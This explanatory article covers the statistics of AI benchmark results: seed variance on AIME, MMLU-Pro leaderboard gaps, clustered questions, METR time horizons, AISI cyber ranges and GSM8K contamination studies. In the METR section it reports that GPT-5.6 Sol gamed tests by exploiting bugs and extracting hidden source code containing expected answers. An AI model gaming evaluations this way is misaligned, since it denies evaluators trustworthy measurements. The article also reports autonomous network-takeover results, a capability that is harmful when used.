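The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME and two other benchmarks. In the retest, none of the three Open-RS models improved significantly. Of the models built on R1-Distill, a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, only DeepScaleR made robust gains across benchmarks, according to Hochlehnert's group. The supervised models improved on both contests.

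Hochlehnert and colleagues point out that most of the gains over R1-Distill fall within the range of R1-Distill's own single runs. This is a fair objection to a claim based on one run, but it is too strict for an average of ten. R1-Distill's score has a standard deviation of 4.8 points across seeds, so the average of ten runs has a standard error of 1.5. STILL-3's gain of 6.0 points on AIME 2024 is 2.6 times the standard error of the difference between the two models' averages, yet they list it among the models without a significant improvement.

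They interpret the weaker results on AIME 2025 as overfitting, meaning that the models had become good at the older problems in particular. The newer contest was harder (R1-Distill's own score fell from 28.7% to 22.3%), so a lower score on it is not by itself evidence of overfitting. The evidence has to be that the models' gains over R1-Distill are smaller on AIME 2025 than on the older problems.

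FastCuRL's gain shrank by 2.9 points, which is equal to the standard error of that change from variation between seeds alone. Its gain on AIME 2025 would still be significant in a test that counted only this variation. The evidence against LIMR is stronger, since its gain fell by 10.9 points, almost five times the standard error from seeds.

Extra seeds don't reduce the uncertainty from which 30 problems each contest happened to contain, however. If LIMR's true gain varies from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 30 points, the change between the two years has a further standard error of 7.7 points, and a fall of 10.9 points is no longer conclusive. Oat-Zero shows the same pattern, but it isn't independent confirmation because it started from the same model and faced the same problems. The 2025 contest may also have been too hard to show a modest improvement in skill, since Qwen2.5-Math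 solved only 8.7% of the problems.

Selection could also have contributed. If the developers used AIME 2024 to choose which methods or versions to publish, the published ones would tend to suit those 30 problems by luck, and retesting on the same problems with more seeds would not remove that advantage.

The 2025 contests are close to a fresh draw from the same population of problems, rather than a new kind of task, because the same competition sets similar problems every year. If a gain doesn't appear there, the accuracy shift on AIME-like problems was most likely smaller than it looked. A gain on AIME also may not extend to other kinds of reasoning. Even DeepScaleR scored only 0.5 points higher than R1-Distill on Minerva, another mathematics benchmark.

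### Neighbours on a leaderboard

MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions on 14 subjects, can detect much smaller gaps than a thirty-problem test, but people also use it to compare models whose scores are much closer together. Kotawala examined the ten highest MMLU-Pro scores from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Its top models are well behind today's best. For each pair of adjacent models, he calculated how many questions a test would need to detect a gap as large as the one observed with 80% power.

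| Ranks | Gap (points) | Flips | p-value | Questions needed | Questions needed, grouped by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 3.0% | < 0.0001 | 1,697 | 2,327 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 | 3.0% | < 0.0001 | 778 | 778 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 | 0.4% | 0.13 | 34,092 | 40,660 |
| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 24.5% | < 0.0001 | 433 | 13,621 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 26.0% | < 0.0001 | 5,787 | 39,009 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.08 | 24.0% | 0.87 | 2.7 million | 31 million |
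| 7 and 8 | 0.91 | 4.9% | < 0.0001 | 4,628 | 4,628 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 12.2% | 0.008 | 13,086 | 24,632 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.22 | 20.2% | 0.60 | 314,370 | 1.1 million |

Four of the nine pairs need more than 12,032 questions, and Kotawala calls these unresolved. A pair is resolved if its gap is at least 2.80 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005 or lower. An unresolved gap can therefore still be significant at the 0.05 level, as the gap between ranks 8 and 9 is. If the true gap were exactly 0.86 points, a fresh set of 12,032 questions would have slightly less than an 80% chance of detecting it. Kotawala acknowledges that, for a single pair, the label adds no information beyond the p-value.

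Whether the benchmark can detect a gap between two models depends on the gap's size and on the flip rate, the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Ranks 7 and 8 differ by 0.91 points and ranks 8 and 9 by 0.86, yet detecting the second gap takes almost three times as many questions because the flip rate is more than twice as high. The closely related models at the top of the list answer nearly all questions alike. With 12,032 questions, the smallest detectable gap is 0.4 points when 3% of the questions flip and about 1.3 points when 24% flip.

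Kotawala also compared five smaller models on four older benchmarks, which gave 40 pairs. Eleven were unresolved, including all seven with a gap of 2 points or less. One of those seven was a gap of 0.46 points on HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions. An approximate version of McNemar's test gives it a p-value of 0.049 and the exact version gives 0.054, so a leaderboard that marked significant gaps would mark this one only if it used the approximate version.

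### Questions that share a source

The formulas so far assume that each question is an independent draw, which is not true of questions that come in groups. If every group has m questions, the variance of the score increases by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike the results within a group are. It is 0 when they are no more alike than results from different groups and 1 when they are identical.

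The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, or about 16 per passage. Miller's correction for this grouping tripled the standard error, so the variance rose about ninefold. The benchmark was therefore only about as precise as a test with 1,000 independent questions. If the groups were all the same size, ρ would be about 0.54. Grouping mattered much less for RACE-H, another reading test, which has 3,498 questions on 1,045 passages. The same correction raised its standard error by only 10%.

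A short test is especially imprecise when its problems come from only a few sources. Qiu (2026) showed this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* using GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and recorded the score of one small mathematical model. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals were the same width as with 100, but they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

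With ρ at about 0.74, the design effect for 10 variants per template is 7.7, so 100 problems from ten templates are worth about 13 independent ones. The usual remedy is to estimate the variation between groups from the test itself, but ten templates provide little data for that. Intervals that Qiu constructed by resampling whole templates contained the true score 85% of the time. Estimating ρ beforehand from other problems and widening the intervals accordingly raised that to at least 93%.

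The effect was weaker for SWE-bench Verified, whose programming tasks come from 12 software projects. Testing on 40 tasks from two projects gave about as precise a score as testing on 26 tasks drawn at random from all 12.

When two models are compared, ρ has to be calculated from the differences between their results. If the same passages are hard for both models, much of that shared difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Grouping matters when one model's advantage is concentrated in particular groups.

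Kotawala applied this correction to MMLU-Pro by treating its 14 subjects as groups, and the number of unresolved pairs rose from four to six. The largest change was for ranks 4 and 5. Their ρ was only 0.036, but with an average of 859 questions per subject, it produced a design effect of about 31. Their gap of 6.61 points fell from almost 15 standard errors to 2.6, which is still significant but no longer resolved. The gap of 1.88 points between ranks 5 and 6 fell to 1.6 standard errors and is no longer significant.

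Fourteen is a small number of groups, and the result depends on how the analyst forms them. In 999 of 1,000 resamplings of the subjects, five or six pairs were unresolved. Splitting each subject in half left five unresolved, but grouping the questions by difficulty left all nine unresolved.

Analysts need to group questions by subject if they want to know which model is better on academic questions in general, including subjects that MMLU-Pro leaves out, because the benchmark then samples only 14 subjects. They don't need this correction if they only want to know which model is better on these 14 subjects, in these proportions, because every fresh version of the benchmark would include all 14.

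Qiu found the same distinction in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems sorted by topic and difficulty. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 58% of the time when the mix of topics and difficulty levels changed from draw to draw, and 99% of the time when the mix stayed fixed.

Because the correction by subject uses the variation between tested subjects, it also gives limited evidence of how far a lead might hold on untested ones. This works only if the untested subjects resemble the tested ones about as closely as the tested ones resemble each other.

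### Testing many pairs at once

A ranking of ten models has nine pairs of neighbours and 45 pairs in all. If all the models were equally accurate and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant gap at the 0.05 level would be 37% for nine tests and 90% for 45. Tests on a leaderboard aren't independent, because each model appears in several pairs and all the models answer the same questions, but the risk of a false positive still grows with the number of tests.

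The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. With nine tests, the threshold falls to 0.0056, so the gap between ranks 8 and 9, with a p-value of 0.008, is no longer significant.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The p-value for ranks 8 and 9 is the sixth smallest, so its threshold is 0.05/4, or 0.0125, and the gap is significant after all. The Benjamini–Hochberg method also finds this gap significant. It is even less strict, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results rather than the chance of having any.

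The analyst needs to choose the set of comparisons before seeing the results. Someone who looks at all 45 pairs and picks the most interesting gap has not corrected enough by correcting for nine comparisons, because the Bonferroni threshold for 45 is 0.0011. On Kotawala's older benchmarks, correcting for all 40 comparisons raised the number of unresolved pairs from 11 to 14. On MMLU-Pro, correcting for the nine neighbouring pairs left the number at four, because the other five had p-values far below the new threshold.

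### Gaps that are not significant

On MMLU-Pro, the 0.10-point gap between ranks 3 and 4 is almost the same size as the 0.08-point gap between ranks 6 and 7, and neither is significant. Marking both as ties in a table would hide a large difference in what is known about them.

The models ranked 3 and 4 disagreed on only 52 of the 12,032 questions. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.02 to +0.22 points, so their accuracy on questions like these is equal for most practical purposes. The models ranked 6 and 7 disagreed on 2,888 questions, and the interval runs from −0.79 to +0.96 points, so either model could be better by more than half a point. With a margin of half a point chosen in advance, only the first pair would pass an equivalence test of the kind Singh recommends for compressed models.

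On a short test, a tie is even weaker evidence that two models are equally accurate. If two models each solve 12 of 30 AIME problems, and each solves five that the other misses, the standard error of the difference is 10.5 points. The 95% interval for the difference in their true accuracy then runs from about −21 to +21 points.

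## Ten attempts at one cyber range and a handful of long tasks

AIME has only 30 problems, and some tests have just one task, which the model attempts ten times. These tests are for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs tests of this kind on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Its range "The Last Ones" represents a company's network and divides a complete takeover into 32 steps. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the whole range.

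AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's later *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

### Three successes against six

The newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the older one in 3 of 10, but both success rates are very uncertain. The exact 95% interval is 26% to 88% for the newer checkpoint and 7% to 65% for the older one.

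Fisher's exact test can compare the two checkpoints because it works with unpaired counts. McNemar's test can't, because it needs pairs of results and nothing links one model's fourth attempt to the other's. Fisher's test holds the totals fixed, here 9 successes and 11 failures in 20 attempts. If the two checkpoints were equally good, each of the 167,960 ways of choosing which 9 attempts succeeded would be equally likely. In 62,120 of them, the successes divide at least as unevenly as the observed 6 to 3, in either direction, so the p-value is 62,120/167,960, or 0.37.

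If two models each make ten attempts and one succeeds 3 times, the other would need 9 successes for the difference to be statistically significant, since 8 successes give a p-value of 0.07. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, the test would detect the difference only about one time in eight. Detecting it 80% of the time would take nearly 50 attempts by each model.

Despite the p-value of 0.37, other evidence suggests that the newer checkpoint is stronger. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later explained that this was true of the earlier checkpoint. Scores were also close to the maximum on many of the first benchmarks used to compare GPT-5.5 with the newer checkpoint, which hid the difference. The newer checkpoint then scored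 much higher than GPT-5.5 on harder benchmarks.

AISI also recorded how many steps each model completed. The first Mythos checkpoint averaged 22 of 32, and the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Step counts give more information than a count of complete takeovers. But a model that gets stuck early in an attempt may never reach the later steps, so ten attempts at 32 steps give less information than 320 independent observations would.

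### What one success establishes

A single success shows that the model can do the task under the conditions of the test. AISI concluded from the first three successes that Mythos Preview could take over at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. A government deciding whether to warn companies may care more about this ability than about whether the success rate is 30% or 60%.

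Failures are harder to interpret, because a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt fails ten times in a row 35% of the time. After ten failures in ten attempts, the exact 95% interval for its success rate extends up to 31%. The first Mythos checkpoint could not finish AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the systems that run industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because the model had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. The newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

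The test conditions also limit what the successes show. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit. The ranges had no active defenders, and AISI did not penalize models for actions that would have set off security alerts. AISI said it could not tell from these results whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

### More attempts or more tasks

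Suppose an evaluator draws n tasks at random from a population and lets a model attempt each one K times. Let x be the model's true chance of success on a task. A single attempt at that task has variance σ² = x(1−x), and the variance of the average score is

Var = Var(x)/n + E[σ²]/(nK).

The first term comes from the choice of tasks, and the second from random variation between attempts. A larger K shrinks only the second term, as with repeated attempts at benchmark questions.

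*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results from the research non-profit METR, provides a realistic example. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success on each mixed task was 50%, then Var(x) is 1/6 and E[σ²] is 1/12, so two-thirds of the variance of a single attempt comes from the choice of task. The table gives the standard error of the average score in percentage points.

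| Tasks (n) | 1 attempt each | 10 attempts each | 100 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 41.8 | 40.9 |
| 2 | 35.4 | 29.6 | 28.9 |
| 10 | 15.8 | 13.2 | 12.9 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

An evaluator who makes 100 attempts gets a standard error of 40.9 points if all of them are at one task, 13.2 if they are split evenly over ten tasks, and 5.0 if each is at a different task. Evaluators may still be tempted to repeat tasks, because another attempt takes only computing time, while someone has to design and build another range.

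With one task, the first term stays at Var(x) no matter how many attempts the model makes. We can't estimate Var(x) from these data either, because it depends on differences between networks and the data come from only one. With a thousand attempts at The Last Ones, we could measure the newer checkpoint's success rate on that range to within about 3 percentage points, but we would still not know more about its performance on other networks.

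Testing on two cyber ranges is barely better than testing on one. The newer checkpoint succeeded 60% of the time on one range and 30% on the other. If the two ranges were a random sample of such networks, the usual 95% confidence interval for the checkpoint's average success rate would be 45% plus or minus 191 percentage points, which includes every possible rate from 0% to 100%.

### A horizon in hours

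METR's tests have many more tasks, but only a few at the length that matters most for the newest models. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model is predicted to complete half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert takes, not the time the model takes. METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses estimates for tasks without reliable times.

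In a March 2026 post on its statistical model, METR (2026) set out the curve that it fits to each model's results. With t for the human time and h for the horizon, the curve is equivalent to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2. The slope, β, determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task. If β is 0.5, its chance on the one-hour task is 67%, and its 80% horizon falls from one hour to 15 minutes.

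A program finds the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. The tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR gives each task in a large family less weight so that no family dominates.

The confidence interval comes from a bootstrap. The program draws families at random with replacement, then does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task. It fits the curve again to get a new horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval. Because the program redraws tasks as well as attempts, the interval reflects both terms of the variance formula.

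The intervals are wide. METR first put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Writing for METR (2026) in January, one of the method's main authors had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, but the author still thought it made little sense to care whether a model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

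### At the end of the task list

METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take a person at least 8 hours, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those 31. Only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours.

METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of that interval is almost twice the length of the longest task, so it depends on the shape of the curve where there are no data. When METR added the model to its chart in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

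For a model whose time horizon is this close to the length of the suite's longest tasks, better results can lower the estimated horizon. When METR changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make a flatter curve fit better. Because the suite has few long tasks to constrain the flatter curve, it falls to 50% at a longer task length.

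A few tasks can have a similar effect. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at this type of problem.

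AISI has the same difficulty with a separate suite of shorter cyber tasks, which it uses to calculate an 80% horizon. Only six of these tasks take an expert 8 hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Even if the six were a random sample of long cyber tasks, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share that Mythos Preview can reliably complete would start at 54%. AISI says its horizons apply to other cyber tasks "so long as they are similar to those in our narrow cyber suite".

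### Changing the tasks or the scoring

METR used its larger task suite to re-estimate the time horizons of models it had already measured. The table shows horizons for four of these models in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
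| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

METR had also changed the software that runs the tests. With the new software and the original tasks, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 270 minutes. The increase from 289 to 320 minutes therefore combines a small decrease from the change in software, a larger increase from the change in tasks, and chance variation between runs.

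All the new estimates in the table lie within the old intervals except the later GPT-4's, which is just below. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, and METR kept 155 of the original 170. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and if so, the two suites sample different populations of questions.

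Measured progress was also faster on the new suite. For models released since 2023, the horizon doubled every 131 days, compared with every 165 days on the old suite.

Results also depend on how the evaluator scores an attempt. METR (2026) began a standard evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

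Counting those attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, at least nine times the length of the longest task. Discarding them leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data and gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

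Each interval covers the uncertainty under one scoring rule, but not the uncertainty about which rule to use. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, but based that judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

### Errors in the human times

The bootstrap also treats each task's human time as known. METR found that about 80% of individual human attempts were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. Some tasks rank among the longest partly because their times are overestimated, which makes the best models' horizons too long. By one rough calculation, correcting for this would shorten those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

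Another correction works in the opposite direction. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, so a person who gives up after 8 hours has no effect on the result. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' intervals by 14%.

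Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. If every human time were twice as long, every horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same. But the estimated growth rate could be wrong if the error in human times depends on task length, for example because stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

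Equal multiples of human time may also represent unequal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

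### Other domains and messier work

All these intervals are for tasks like those in METR's suite. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same method to other sets of tasks. It found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, mathematics contests and software, doubling every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen, so a model with a 100-minute horizon on software might have a horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes on these tasks.

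Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when evaluators judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The human times also come from professionals who start with no more context than the model, so someone who already knows the code may finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

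In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

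Those results are direct evidence about a different kind of work, but they cover only a few kinds of judgement, and METR's staff judged evaluation designs intended for their own use.

Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and argues that METR's chart badly overstates what models can do in real jobs. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where tasks were messier than METR's and models could handle only far shorter ones. At OpenAI, he writes, the 80% horizon on internal work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. Unlike METR's data, these come from the kind of work that an employer cares about. But employees choose which tasks to give a model, and they may hand over harder ones as it improves. That could make the horizon grow more slowly than it would on a fixed set of tasks.

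## Rewriting a grade-school mathematics test

METR's tasks differ from most jobs in many ways, so it is hard to tell why a model does worse outside the suite. In a simpler experiment, researchers write new questions that match an old benchmark's in subject, style and difficulty, then give both sets to the same models. If both sets come from the same population of questions, a model's two scores should differ only by chance.

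Much of this work concerns GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021, with 1,319 of them reserved for testing. In one problem, James sends a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the task is to work out how many pages he writes in a year. The main studies date from 2024, and the best models now solve such problems easily, so the results describe older models, but researchers still use the method of rewriting test problems.

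### New pictures for an old test

The design comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. They drew candidate pictures from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and produced 10,000 new pictures for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

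Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. Let A and A′ be a model's scores on the old and new tests, and let p and p′ be its true accuracies on the two populations. The drop then has three parts:

A − A′ = (A − p) + (p − p′) + (p′ − A′).

The gap p′ − A′ is sampling error, at most about 1 point with 10,000 pictures. The gap A − p can be larger if researchers have tuned their models to the particular pictures in the old test. The gap p − p′ is positive if the new pictures are harder.

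A single model's scores can't separate tuning from difficulty, so Recht's group compared models from a whole decade. Later models had benefited from more rounds of tuning on the same test, and should have lost more if tuning was the cause. They lost less. The best model on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method called random features fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. On ImageNet, a straight line fitted the results well:

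new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%.

A lead of 1 point on the old test therefore became a lead of about 1.1 points on the new one, and the order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate pictures, the models' accuracies were almost exactly the same as on the old test.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the extra difficulty to a statistical error. Recht's group had matched pictures on selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who agreed that a picture showed what its label said. With only a few workers per picture, some ambiguous pictures get high frequencies by chance, and a pool with more ambiguous pictures contains more of these. After Engstrom's group remeasured the frequencies and corrected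 for this, 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. A careful copy of a test can therefore be harder than the original without its makers noticing.

### Four explanations for a drop

With word problems, a lower score on new questions has four possible explanations, and each calls for a different comparison.

| Explanation | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Chance | The size of the drop against its standard error |
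| Harder questions | The scores of people, or of models that can't have seen the old test, on both sets |
| Memorised questions | Leaked questions against equally hard questions that did not leak |
| Brittle method | The same problem in different words, with its difficulty unchanged |

A model has a brittle method if it can solve a problem in one form but not in another that requires the same reasoning. Several explanations can be true of the same model.

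### 1,205 new problems

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a new test built at the company Scale AI. Human annotators wrote the problems without help from any language model. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed a similar number of steps. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed that check and 1,375 passed a further review. The researchers kept 1,205, chosen so that the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with larger numbers.

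They also checked whether the two tests were equally hard. Annotators tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five and succeeded in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing (a p-value of about 0.11). Fourteen people given 15 minutes for each test solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, but that is too few people to rule out a modest difference in difficulty. Two models that predate GSM8K did about equally well on both tests, but they were poor at mathematics, so their scores are also weak evidence that the tests were equally hard.

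For a model that gets 80% right, the standard error of the difference between tests of these sizes is 1.6 points, and a drop must exceed 3.1 points to be significant. The largest drop was 8 points, or five standard errors. (An article at the time, Tom's Guide's *AI models are getting better at grade school math*, gave the maximum as 13, but the current version of the paper gives 8.)

The Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k than on the original test at almost every size and version. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The strongest models of the time, including Gemini, GPT and Claude, scored about the same on both tests. Some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard scored much lower on GSM1k.

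If GSM1k were simply harder, models with similar GSM8K scores should have lost similar amounts. Their losses differed, which is better evidence against extra difficulty than the fourteen people provide. Uneven losses also affect comparisons between models. On ImageNet, all the models lost roughly the same amount, so the differences between them stayed about the same. On GSM1k, a model with a 5-point lead on GSM8K could lose 8 points while its rival lost none, leaving it 3 points behind.

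The drops do not imply that the models could only recite answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as Llama2-70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters.

### Looking for memorised questions

A model tends to assign a higher probability to text that it has seen in training. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how probable each model found the GSM8K test questions, using

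(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is the i-th token and c is the number of characters in the question. Dividing by c makes the figures comparable between models that split text into tokens differently.

Models that found the questions more probable also tended to lose more on GSM1k. The rank correlation was 0.36, with a p-value of 0.03. (The abstract calls this number r², which would make the relationship look stronger than it is. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in ranks.)

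Some models did not fit the pattern. Mixtral-8x22b had the lowest probability and its instruction-tuned version had the highest, yet their scores fell by similar amounts. Math-Shepherd's score fell a lot despite a low probability. The Llemma models had a high probability but their scores fell little, although their developers had found a few GSM8K questions in the training data. Zhang's group concluded that leaked questions were only part of the cause. Developers might also have trained on problems written to resemble GSM8K, or used GSM8K scores to choose which version of a model to release.

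A model that did well on GSM1k might still have memorised GSM8K. Suppose that its true accuracy is p, and that it has memorised a random share m of the old test's answers. Its score on the old test is then p + m(1−p), so on new questions it drops by

m(1 − p).

If a model has memorised 20% of the original questions (m = 20%), its score drops by 8 points on the new test if its true accuracy is 60%, but by only 1 point if its true accuracy is 95%, because it would have solved most of the memorised questions anyway. Zhang and colleagues favour a similar explanation for the strongest models. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and that the company is unlikely to have kept leaked questions out of that model alone.

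Researchers can isolate the effect of memorisation by deliberately adding test questions to a model's training data. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) first trains models without any of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, then trains them further on data that include 660 of those questions but not the other 659. If the two halves are equally hard, any extra gain on the 660 comes from having seen them. The study also rewords every question while keeping its numbers and answer, so a model can't succeed merely by matching the exact text.

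### Fifty versions of one hundred problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), mostly at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, which gave 50 sets of 100 new questions, and tested 25 models. Most models scored lower on the variants than on the original 100. The researchers suggested that the originals might have leaked into training data, and hypothesised that the models were imitating reasoning steps from training instead of reasoning logically.

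They also found it striking that a model's score varied between the 50 sets, since only names and numbers had changed. But some variation is inevitable. For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, the standard deviation of scores on sets of 100 independent questions is

√(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 4 points.

The score would be below 72% or above 88% on about one set in twenty, and the best and worst scores from 50 sets would typically be 18 points apart. The table compares calculations like this with Apple's results.

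| Model | Original 100 (%) | Variants, average (%) | Standard deviation between sets | Expected for independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74 | 74.6 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Phi-2 | 53 | 41.4 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42 | 30.5 | 3.5 | 4.6 |

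All 25 models' scores varied less from set to set than they would if the questions were independent. Every set contains one version of each of the same 100 templates, so the mix of easy and hard problems stays the same and only the names and numbers change.

### Which declines exceed chance

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) makes this argument about variation, then tests whether the declines are statistically significant. It applies Fisher's exact test to each model separately and finds no significant difference for 21 of the 25. Gemma-7b, Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 did significantly worse on the variants, and Llama3-8b did significantly better.

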